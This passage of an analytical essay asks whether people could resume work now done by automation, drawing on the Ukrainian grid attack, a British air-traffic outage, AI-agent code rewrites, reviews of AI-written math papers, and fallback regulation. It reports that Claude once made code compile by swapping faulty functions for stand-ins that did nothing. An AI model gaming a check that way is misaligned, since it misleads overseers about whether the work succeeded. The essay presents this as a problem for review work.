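Ukrainian electricity companies had kept much more of their ability to operate by hand when attackers broke into their control systems on 23 December 2015. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. Three regional companies lost control of their networks within about half an hour of one another, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert that the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with the companies' staff.

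Operators at one company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers then tried to stop the companies from recovering by wiping computers, flooding a call centre with calls and overwriting the software in the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. Even after shutting the attackers out, the operators could not close the breakers from their desks.

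After a cyber attack on the Ukrainian power grid, three electricity companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations, where they restored power within six hours. At one company, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by SANS, a cybersecurity training firm, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats.

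This was possible because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, as E&E News reports, and the companies had crews who knew where the substations were and which breakers to look for. The old controls had remained in place when remote control arrived, though nobody had kept them as protection against hackers.

The amount of work was also small. Crews had to visit each substation, but the number of substations doesn't grow when a computer can switch them faster. That makes the job more like running the chemical plant described earlier than checking parcels at the customs office. Crews spend most of their time driving. If a crew needs an hour and a half per substation, it can deal with four in six hours, so 13 crews could cover 50. If each substation takes three hours, covering 50 in the same time takes 25 crews. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's emergency team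 for industrial control systems, told E&E News that a utility with staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one scattered across several states.

Three American experts proposed copying Ukraine's accidental advantage by putting more people and non-programmable backup controls on the most important parts of the grid. One recalled a man who used to sleep at a substation with his dog and changed the settings when someone told him to. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, preferred better software and called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward". But the attackers in Ukraine used stolen passwords and the companies' own control software, so patching alone would not have kept them out, and manual controls limited the damage once they were in.

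Power came back long before normal operations did. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Customers had electricity, but if another fault occurred, someone would have to drive out to deal with it. The companies could have avoided the drive by keeping a person at every substation. Covering three shifts a day at 50 substations would take about 250 employees, each working 220 days a year, or one employee for every 900 customers who lost power. A utility could hire that many people, but at a noticeable cost to its customers.

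### Comparing the results

| Work done by hand | How long | What people achieved | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering British flight plans, August 2023 | 5 hours 55 minutes | 7.5% of the normal busy rate | About 1,900 of the flights forecast for the day |
| Reconnecting Ukrainian substations, December 2015 | Up to 6 hours | Power restored to all three regions | Electricity for 225,000 customers, for several hours |
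| Running the Ukrainian substations afterwards | More than two months | Supply continued | Quick response to new faults |

The British staff were no less capable than the Ukrainian crews, but they had to handle 800 items an hour with equipment designed for far fewer. The crews had a fixed list of breakers to close, a manual control for each one, and hours to do the work. When voltage surged across Spain in 2025, operators had only seconds to respond, so manual switches did not help.

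In another NATS failure, on 14 June 2023, a fault in a local network forced staff to coordinate flights with other control centres by hand, which caused 12,395 minutes of delay. Delays on 28 August totalled 65,250 minutes, about five times as much. But this comparison understates the August failure, because cancelled flights add nothing to a count of delays. Reporting how many items people completed and how many they would normally have handled avoids this problem.

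### Why an outage is an imperfect test

The British staff and the Ukrainian crews both still had working systems to rely on. Controllers at Swanwick had radar and a computer system that sent each flight's details to the right desk, and Eurocontrol's software was still checking plans and assigning departure times. The seven minutes per plan is therefore how long a person took at a working terminal. In Ukraine, the attack hit the regional networks that deliver electricity to customers. Power stations and the national transmission grid kept running, so the crews had a live supply to reconnect. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the national power system as low. If the software behind power stations, transmission and local networks stopped together, people would have to do far more at once, with less help.

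People also work differently in an emergency. NATS found that some staff came in early, stayed after their shifts or took calls while off duty on a public holiday. A manager cannot count on that for six months, because tired people would make more mistakes and some would leave. The amount of work done per hour in a short outage therefore probably overstates what the same team could sustain.

An outage also makes people look less capable than they are in other ways. Nobody has time to recruit, train the staff at Prestwick or buy more terminals. The work is also harder than it would be with notice, because customers still behave as if the automation were running. On 28 August airlines were operating a full holiday timetable and kept changing it to escape the delays. If they had known months earlier that Britain would process flight plans by hand, they could have scheduled fewer flights and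 agreed to make fewer late changes.

Some of the loss came from uncertainty. NATS lifted its last restrictions at 18:03, but at 20:30 it expected only four arrivals an hour at Gatwick airport, where about 20 would be normal. Airlines had already cancelled flights because nobody could tell them when the fault would end, and crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. Slow typing alone therefore does not explain the day's 26% shortfall in flights, since there was spare capacity in the evening. A planned return to manual working would have its own drawbacks, but airlines would not have to guess from hour to hour how long the disruption would last.

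The Ukrainian companies came closest to a lasting return to manual operation, and their two months of running this way are more informative than the six hours that made the news. But they were waiting for replacement equipment, so they had no reason to hire permanent substation staff or redesign the network to need less switching. A company would do those things first if it knew the remote controls were never coming back.

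## Software and research produced by AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do a good deal of the work that programmers and mathematicians did without AI a few years ago. Most of those people are still in their jobs and their skills have had little time to fade, whereas the clerks who settled share trades by hand in 1968 retired long ago. If people could not take back the work that agents now do, the likely reason would therefore be its volume.

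People could go back to producing software and research themselves, or they could let agents produce it and check the results. Checking usually takes less time, since most people can read a program faster than they can write one. But agents can now write far more than employers would have paid people to write, and all of it may need checking.

### Projects that nobody would have staffed

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer running the job. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works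 for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is an interested party's account.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as 800,000 lines of Rust (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The work took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in AI fees. Toub's colleagues reviewed it and wrote the code that connects it to other programs (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*), though headlines credited a single engineer. Toub estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

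Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. At 1,320 productive hours each, that is 3,960 hours. Doing it in 11 days would have taken 60 engineers, and Brooks's law makes it doubtful that they could have divided the work so finely. But nobody needed the new version that quickly. Sumner writes that without agents, the team would have kept the old code and gone on fixing its bugs one at a time.

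These projects are therefore the kind of new demand Dupuit described, which appears only when the price falls. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other large rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. Shopify is replacing the shared code behind its mobile apps with two separate programs, one in Swift and one in Kotlin. Companies used to share code because writing and maintaining the same feature twice cost too much. That saving matters less when agents write the code, but Shopify will have two programs to maintain.

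### Reading half a million lines

At 400 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines takes about 1,340 hours. Twenty reviewers working six hours a day could finish in 11 days.

Careful code review is slow. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, recommend reviewing no more than 200 lines an hour, and found that reviewers at that pace caught only a little over half of the defects in code. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco and advised staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour.

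The new code is also longer than the old. Sumner's translation added 1,009,272 lines, which may include comments, and Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust by July.

| Code to read | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Reviewers for 11 days | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Reviewers for 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zig, 535,496 lines | 1,339 | 20 | 2,677 | 41 |
| Rust in July, about 780,000 lines | 1,950 | 30 | 3,900 | 59 |
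| All lines added, 1,009,272 | 2,523 | 38 | 5,046 | 76 |

Checking a translation also means looking at the original, which could add about two-thirds to the reading time for the July version.

Only the agents' own speed set the 11-day limit, so the reviewers could have taken longer. Three engineers, each reading 400 lines an hour, could have checked all 780,000 lines in about 108 working days, or five months. That is about half the time they would have needed to write the program, but the project would have lost much of the speed that made it attractive.

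Reading GitHub's 800,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours, which five full-time reviewers could have managed within the 14.5 weeks. But Jovanović notes that nobody read all of them. GitHub chose a lighter check than its staff could have done, much as NATS chose not to keep hundreds of spare typists.

### Changes that keep arriving

A product in development changes every day. Programmers usually propose each change as a "pull request", which someone approves before it joins the shared code. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the code behind Copilot Cowork, an AI agent for office work. AI agents had written most of the code.

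If the nine engineers had spent six hours only reviewing, they would have had 2.7 minutes for each change. Instead, automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. If 5% of the changes needed a person, the engineers could have spent 53 minutes on each. This reduces the load in the same way as the port that stopped taking automatic rebookings, but if the software marks a dangerous change as routine, no person will look at it.

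If a person had instead spent half an hour reviewing each of the 1,211 changes, that day's work would have required 101 reviewers, or about eleven for each engineer on the team. The world has very roughly 30 million professional programmers. If 2.5 million of them, about one in twelve, produced code at this rate, reviewing it all would occupy all the others. Few teams come close to that rate, though, and many of the changes may have been tiny.

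Review can limit progress at much lower volumes. In May 2025 Microsoft began testing a coding agent on dotnet/runtime, the core code of its .NET programming platform. The agent opened 878 pull requests in ten months, fewer than the Cowork team merged in a day. Even so, the .NET team found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the limit on progress, according to daily.dev. The .NET team merged 535 of the requests and reported a success rate of 67.9%. If that rate excludes undecided requests, about 90 were still open.

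Companies carry out reviews before they buy or release software. Canale (2026) argues in *The Last Human Gate* that automating most of these reviews can increase the total human work. Suppose a firm's staff do 20 hard reviews that take three hours each and 80 easy ones that take half an hour each, for a total of 100 hours. Agents then take over the easy reviews, but a person spends 15 minutes checking each result, which takes 20 hours. The hard reviews still take 60 hours. If correcting mistakes and maintaining the system takes another 25 hours, the staff now work 105 hours.

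Canale also tested three models on 300 invented projects, each of which had to pass several reviews. The best model got 95% of individual reviews right, but it got every review right in only 77% of projects, because one mistake in any review counted against the whole project. An ordinary rule-based program got all 1,700 reviews right. It was given the policies and facts in a tidy form, which companies often lack. Companies that have them in that form could use such a program as a fallback to replace the agent without extra staff.

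### What automated tests leave for people

Bun already had a large collection of automated tests, written to work whatever language Bun used. They made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and merged the new code only after it had passed them all. Two other copies of Claude had reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real errors and read much of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side.

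At least 19 new faults got through. In one, a line that kept track of files was inside a check that Rust removes from the finished program, so the feature worked in the version developers use for debugging but broke in the one users receive. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. People reading every line might not have done better, given how many defects Kemerer and Paulk's reviewers missed. Requiring people to read everything would take a lot of work and would not guarantee safer software.

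A test can also pass for the wrong reason. When Sumner asked for code that would compile (translate into a runnable program without errors), Claude got it to compile by replacing some of the faulty functions with stand-ins that did nothing. Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. In dotnet/runtime, about two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and daily.dev's summary mentions the danger that such tests treat a program's mistakes as correct behaviour. Someone who understands the program's purpose still has to decide what the tests should check.

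### Checking 722 mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "The beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

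The restored-skill test does not work well for this kind of research, because mathematicians had not solved these problems before the model did. Nobody knows how many people it would take to produce the same proofs, or whether any number would be enough.

If an expert needs 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 22 people working for a year. The world has many more mathematicians than that, but few of them can judge any particular paper. For example, one of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day concerned Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a very specialised part of geometry.

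OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on the same construction. If agents keep building on results that nobody has checked, one mistake could invalidate many more papers. Starting the checks with the papers that others depend on would limit the damage.

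Computers can take over much of this reading. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician, or a model, can write a proof precisely enough for a small program to check every step. Suppose half of the 722 papers came with such proofs, and each of those papers needed four hours of an expert's time instead of 40. The total would fall from 28,880 hours to about 15,900, and the number of experts needed would fall from 22 to 12.

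The expert would spend those four hours checking whether the model had proved the right statement. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intended. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a familiar-looking statement that uses subtraction can mean something different in Lean. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes any claim about "all" such objects true but uninformative. Experts also have to judge whether a correct result is new and whether it matters.

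### Security repairs

Mathematicians can take years to check a proof, but a security repair has to be installed before attackers can exploit the flaw, and attackers can use agents too. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose they then need two weeks to build an attack, and a company needs five days to test and install the repair. The company has a margin of nine days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the attack is ready four days before the repair is installed. Extra staff could install the repair on more machines at once, but they could not shorten a test that has to run for two days.

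Agents and automated tools can also find more flaws to repair. Sumner's team continuously runs a program that feeds unusual input to the parts of Bun that read files and code. By July it had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed repairs. Claude wrote the repairs and people reviewed them. This is very little human work for a single project, because people see only what the program finds.

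Keeping up is harder when reports arrive from thousands of projects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts record how serious newly reported flaws are, which products they affect, and other details. The analysts fell far behind in early 2024. In March 2025 NIST said that they were back to roughly their old pace, but that the number of reports had risen by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. This is close to a real-life version of the restored-skill test, and the analysts failed it because returning to their old pace was not enough to keep up. If that pace had just matched the old volume, it would now cover only 76% of the reports.

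NIST could close a gap of that size by hiring. It could also analyse only the most serious flaws, at the risk of misjudging which those are. But a software maker that stopped using agents would be like an e-mail provider that gave up its spam filter. It would face the same attackers with slower defences, and their agents could still find just as many flaws.

### If the agents stopped

If every coding agent stopped tomorrow, Bun and GitHub's Copilot program would keep their new code, although Copilot itself would have no model to work with. Mathematicians could still use the published proofs. The Cowork engineers could still change their product, but if each merged two pull requests a day, the team would merge 18 instead of 1,211. Users would wait longer for new features, and many mathematical problems would stay open longer. These delays would be much less serious than the customs office's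 first morning without its software, when almost none of the day's parcels would clear.

People on GitHub's team kept adding features and shipping releases while AI agents replaced the product's underlying code, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Most of the staff needed for development at a slower, human pace are therefore already in place.

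Slower progress could turn into failure if people cannot keep up with maintenance. Programs need repairs when someone finds a security flaw or when software they depend on changes, and this work tends to grow with the amount of code in use. If one engineer can maintain 50,000 lines, GitHub's 800,000 lines need 16 engineers, which is an ordinary team. If agents wrote ten times as much code over the next few years and GitHub came to depend on it, the company would need 160 engineers. It could reduce that work somewhat by dropping features, but customers might by then have built their own products on them.

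Those engineers would also have to understand the code. Sumner kept the Rust version of Bun very close to the original, so that anyone who knew the Zig code could follow the new code. For now, users can go back to the last Zig version, though it will become less useful as the team adds fixes and features only to the Rust version. Copilot Cowork has no older version written by people. Its team started from nothing in January 2026, had agents write most of the code, and released the product worldwide about four and a half months later. The engineers wrote the specifications and chose the overall design, so they know what the program is meant to do, but they might still need months to learn how the code does it. A serious security flaw during that time could force them to shut down part of the service.

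## How to measure the gap and set a threshold

People cannot resume a function if its essential load, at the slowest tolerable speed and with the best simple tools, needs more staff than the feasible workforce. They also cannot resume it if the time margin stays negative even when the function is slowed as much as users could accept. Anyone giving a verdict has to state the notice and budget assumed, as in "not within a year, at twice today's cost".

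Here, "simple tools" means programs that staff can test, predict and repair, such as a search tool or a form that rejects impossible entries. Tools that make most of the decisions do not count.

### Adding the conditions one at a time

The customs office receives 400,000 declarations on an average day, and a clerk working by hand can check 100. Suppose 600,000 arrive every Monday, and the office promises to clear each parcel on the day it arrives. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above.

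| Condition added | Clerks needed on duty | Clerks available | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's staff, same-day clearance | 6,000 | 40 | 0.007 |
| A year's notice to recruit and train | 6,000 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Clearance by the next day | 4,000 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Only the essential quarter of the work | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
| A simple program that cuts handling time by two-thirds | 333 | 400 | 1.2 |

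Only the last row shows that people could take the function back. Next-day clearance helps because clerks can spread Monday's extra parcels over the rest of the week, though the total work stays the same.

A deadline could reverse the conclusion again. Suppose shopping websites ask the office to approve each parcel while the customer is paying, and wait only two seconds for an answer. A clerk with the simple program takes 72 seconds, so the time margin is minus 70 seconds and adding clerks would not help. If the websites could take the order first and wait for approval before posting the parcel, the margin would be positive and the ratio of 1.2 would matter.

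That ratio is also uncertain. The essential share might be anywhere from 15% to 40%, the handling time from one to two minutes, and the available workforce from 250 to 600. The office would then need between 167 and 889 clerks, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.28 to 3.6. The extremes are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the result is still undecided. An operator should claim that people can resume a function only if the whole plausible range is above 1, and should rule it out only if the whole range is below 1. Here the easiest way to narrow the range is to time some clerks for a week.

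### What an operator would have to report

An outsider would need seven figures to check a verdict. Several are public for some functions, but no function examined so far has all seven public.

| Figure | What is public today | How an operator could make fallback look easier |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, on average and at the busiest time | Share trading and British grid dispatch; for large platforms, removals but not posts screened | Count only the items that led to some action |
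| Handling time | Very little; for TikTok, an allegation in a lawsuit | Time the best staff on easy items |
| Deadline | Known where a rule sets it, as in share settlement | Quote an official limit that is looser than what users rely on |
| Machine-generated share | Estimates by researchers with access to full message records | Label awkward human requests as automatic |
| Trained staff | Moderators for large platforms in the EU | Include people who supervise the software but have never done the work |
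| Workstations | Rarely known; an inquiry revealed NATS's seven terminals | Include terminals that need the failed system |
| Date and result of the last manual drill | Outages are the nearest substitute | Hold the drill on a quiet morning with hand-picked staff |

Some operators would rather exaggerate the gap to avoid a duty to keep reserve staff. They could count every automatic request in the load and treat their current employees as the most they could ever hire. Regulators should therefore collect the raw figures and calculate the ratio themselves. Someone other than the operator should also decide which work is essential, since users suffer when the rest is lost.

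The figures can be partly checked against one another. Suppose a company reports that its reviewers handle 20,000 hard items a day at five minutes each, or about 1,667 hours a day. If its payroll shows 2,500 hours of reviewing a day, the true handling time is probably closer to seven and a half minutes.

### How much warning a growing load gives

A function that people could take back today may soon outgrow them. If the load grows at a steady rate, the warning time in years is

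ln(W ÷ N) ÷ ln(1 + g)

where W is the feasible workforce, N is the staff required now, g is the annual growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a company needs 2,300 people now, could never assemble more than 20,000, and has a load growing by 40% a year. It has about 6.4 years before the load passes its ceiling. If recruiting and training take two years, it has to start within 4.4.

Growth of 40% is realistic, since TikTok's removal figures imply that uploads grew by about 38% a year between 2022 and 2026. The company would have 11.9 years at 20% growth and 3.1 years at 100%.

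At 40% growth, the company would gain only about two years of warning if it could assemble 40,000 people instead of 20,000. Halving the essential load would add the same. If the feasible workforce also shrank by 10% a year, as former staff retired or took other jobs, the warning time would fall from 6.4 years to 4.9.

The formula also gives a better threshold than a coverage ratio of 1, which is too late to start recruiting unless growth slows. The company's load almost doubles (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) during the two years it spends recruiting, so it has to begin while its ratio is still about 2. In general, an organisation has to begin by the time its ratio falls to (1 + g)^R, where R is the number of years that recruiting and training take.

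Growth often slows, as it did for American telephone calls, so operators should recalculate the warning time every year. They should use growth in the essential load, which can rise faster than total volume as people come to rely on a service. The formula doesn't cover deadlines, which can shorten suddenly when a rival installs faster equipment.

### Automation density

Santander AI Lab, a research group at the Spanish bank, has published a measure that seems to cover similar ground. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, set out a procedure for deciding which jobs a firm should automate. To catch the combined effect of many separate decisions, they calculate a process's automation density:

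density = minutes per case in the automated tasks ÷ minutes per case in all tasks

A density of 0.80 or more triggers a warning, unless regulation requires a person at one of the steps. The paper's example is a loan application with five steps of roughly equal length. If the bank automates all five, the density is 1.00 and the warning applies. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting step, where the bank decides whether to lend, the density is 0.80 and the exemption prevents the warning.

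Suppose each step takes 12 minutes by hand and the bank receives 100 applications a day. Doing the four automated steps by hand would take 80 hours of work a day, or about 13 people working six productive hours each. At 10,000 applications a day, it would take 8,000 hours and about 1,333 people. The density is 0.80 in both cases. Weighting each task by the number of applications would not help, because that number cancels out of the fraction.

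Density measures how much of a process an organisation has handed over to automation, although Rodríguez Arias and colleagues write in an appendix that it quantifies how much the organisation can no longer operate manually. A bank that automated everything but kept enough trained staff in reserve to resume the work at once would still score 1.00. The exemption has a similar weakness, since a legal duty to supervise one step does not ensure that anyone is available to do the other four.

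Another appendix lists all 40 of the procedure's inputs, and none of them is the number of items. The closest is a frequency category with options such as "daily" and "per_case", which is the same for ten cases a day as for ten million. The number of employees in the role is used only to score the effect on the workforce, and any number above 50 gets the same score.

There is also a yes-or-no entry for whether a manual backup exists. The customs office could truthfully answer yes, because its forty clerks still check parcels by hand. Under the published formulas, that answer lowers the resilience risk score by 0.10. The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.70 passes.

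Rodríguez Arias and colleagues designed the procedure for use before a firm automates, when the people who do the work are still there and nobody knows how far demand will grow. But they also project the scores up to five years ahead, and assume that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. Growth in volume would raise that risk. It would be easy to account for, since the procedure already collects the minutes per task. With the number of cases per day and the number of trained people available, a firm could calculate a coverage ratio. They present the weights and thresholds as the lab's own expert judgement, and a study comparing the procedure with past decisions has no results yet.

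Research on automation more generally also overlooks growth in the amount of work. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. The main lasting effects on people that they identified did not include such growth, but were changes in readiness to intervene, changes in adaptability, and loss of skill.

### Drills

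Shelby argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) that a fallback is "fictional" if a firm has let the manual process lapse, whatever its risk register records. In one of Shelby's examples, a financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and has a call centre that could take over all of them. Shelby warns that the firm will be tempted to cut the centre's staff. Growth can also leave the centre too small, even without cuts. If customers ask three times as many questions because the assistant makes it so easy, a centre that could once handle them all can handle only a third.

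A drill with the right measurements can reveal the gap. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes temporarily removing the AI tool to test whether work continues safely. It also recommends recording how long people wait for expert help and how long they take to restore acceptable performance after a mistake.

The customs office can't stage a full drill because it doesn't have enough clerks. It could give its forty clerks a random 1% of each day's parcels for a week, with the software off and the usual deadlines. If they finished only 3,200 of the 4,000 parcels each day, or 80 per clerk, the full load would need 5,000 clerks. The sample has to be random so that it includes easy parcels as well as hard ones. The drill has to last for days because manual work often gets harder as it goes on, as it did for NATS in 2023.

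A 1% drill tests how fast people work, but not whether the office could find more of them. To test that, the office could recruit and train fifty temporary clerks at short notice and count how many were able to do the job by the deadline. Many recruits may never turn up, as the 2020 US census showed.

Drills also help to maintain skill, but perhaps not enough. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models staff who gain skill from the cases where the AI fails and lose it on the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work this share of cases themselves:

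h = γ ÷ (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must handle half of the cases themselves when the AI fails on one in ten, and 91% when it fails on one in a hundred. *The Institutional Window* puts the share that radiologists must handle above 90%.

The customs office would need about 3,600 clerks a day just to stay in practice if the 91% applied to all parcels. Applying it only to the forty clerks' own caseload would be a modest burden, but only those forty people would keep their skill.

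The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* reports that the 91% falls to about 17% if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as catching a wrong one.

A reliable machine also weakens the case for paying to keep people skilled. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) examines staff who check software changes with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, a skilled person prevents fewer extra errors while it is working, so an organisation that values skill only for its everyday benefit will keep too little of it to cope when the checker is interrupted. A fallback plan should therefore show that existing expertise, plus training the organisation has already committed to, will last until its response takes effect.

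Drill results become outdated as the load grows. If the customs office really had a ratio of 1.2 and its essential load grew by 40% a year, the ratio would fall below 1 in about six and a half months, so an annual drill could miss the change.

### Whether the law requires the capacity to resume

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers stopping a system, not resuming its work by hand, but one of its provisions requires human work to grow with volume. According to the text on the European Commission's site, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work. Where the rule applies, ten times as many matches need ten times as much checking, though confirming a match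 is much less work than finding one in a crowd.

Financial regulation comes closer to a duty to resume. Shelby explains that British financial firms must identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption each can tolerate, and stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. But these rules only require the service to continue, and don't require that people be able to run it. A bank could comply by switching to a second AI supplier, which is reasonable in an outage but doesn't help a society return the function to people.

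The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for fallback staffing in proportion to a system's effect on people's rights and opportunities. Organisations were to maintain the fallback for as long as the system was in use and make it immediately available where time was critical. They were also to publish average and maximum waiting times, which would reveal a volume gap as queues grew. However, the Blueprint, which now survives only on an archived website, was a statement of principles, and it dealt mainly with people who opt out or appeal, not with everyone needing a human at once.

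*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memo M-25-21, sets rules for US agencies. For AI that significantly affects rights or safety, agencies must train operators, offer timely human review of decisions when appropriate, and provide a fail-safe "when practicable". Vought acknowledges in a footnote that people cannot approve the actions of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately. Agencies must also safely discontinue AI that breaks the rules, but the memo does not require them to have people ready to replace it.

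An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of the memo's requirements if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This is easier to argue the further a function has outgrown its staff, so dependence on a function could help exempt it from the requirements. Vought does require agencies to assess the effects of not using a system as well as of using it, and an agency could report its coverage ratio in that assessment.

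Recent bills have mostly concerned stopping or supervising AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists ways to respond to a dangerous system, including slowing it, suspending it and moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version. The last of these would be a machine fallback, like the X-29's analog computers. A 2025 California bill, described in a State Assembly analysis, would have required a person to monitor AI in state-run critical infrastructure in real time and approve its proposed actions. That rule would limit the AI to as many actions as people can approve, but they might still be unable to do the work themselves. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reports that the bill stalled and that its sponsor introduced a narrower one for electricity and gas.

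Montana came closest to requiring that people be able to take back an automated function. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*, the state's bill, introduced in January 2025, would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control. An amended draft from the Montana Legislature shows that lawmakers struck out a requirement to test every year a plan for continuing to run the facility without the AI. The final version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which operators write after they have put the system into use. Even the original wording did not state how much work the test had to cover, so an operator could have passed it by running it when there was little work to do.
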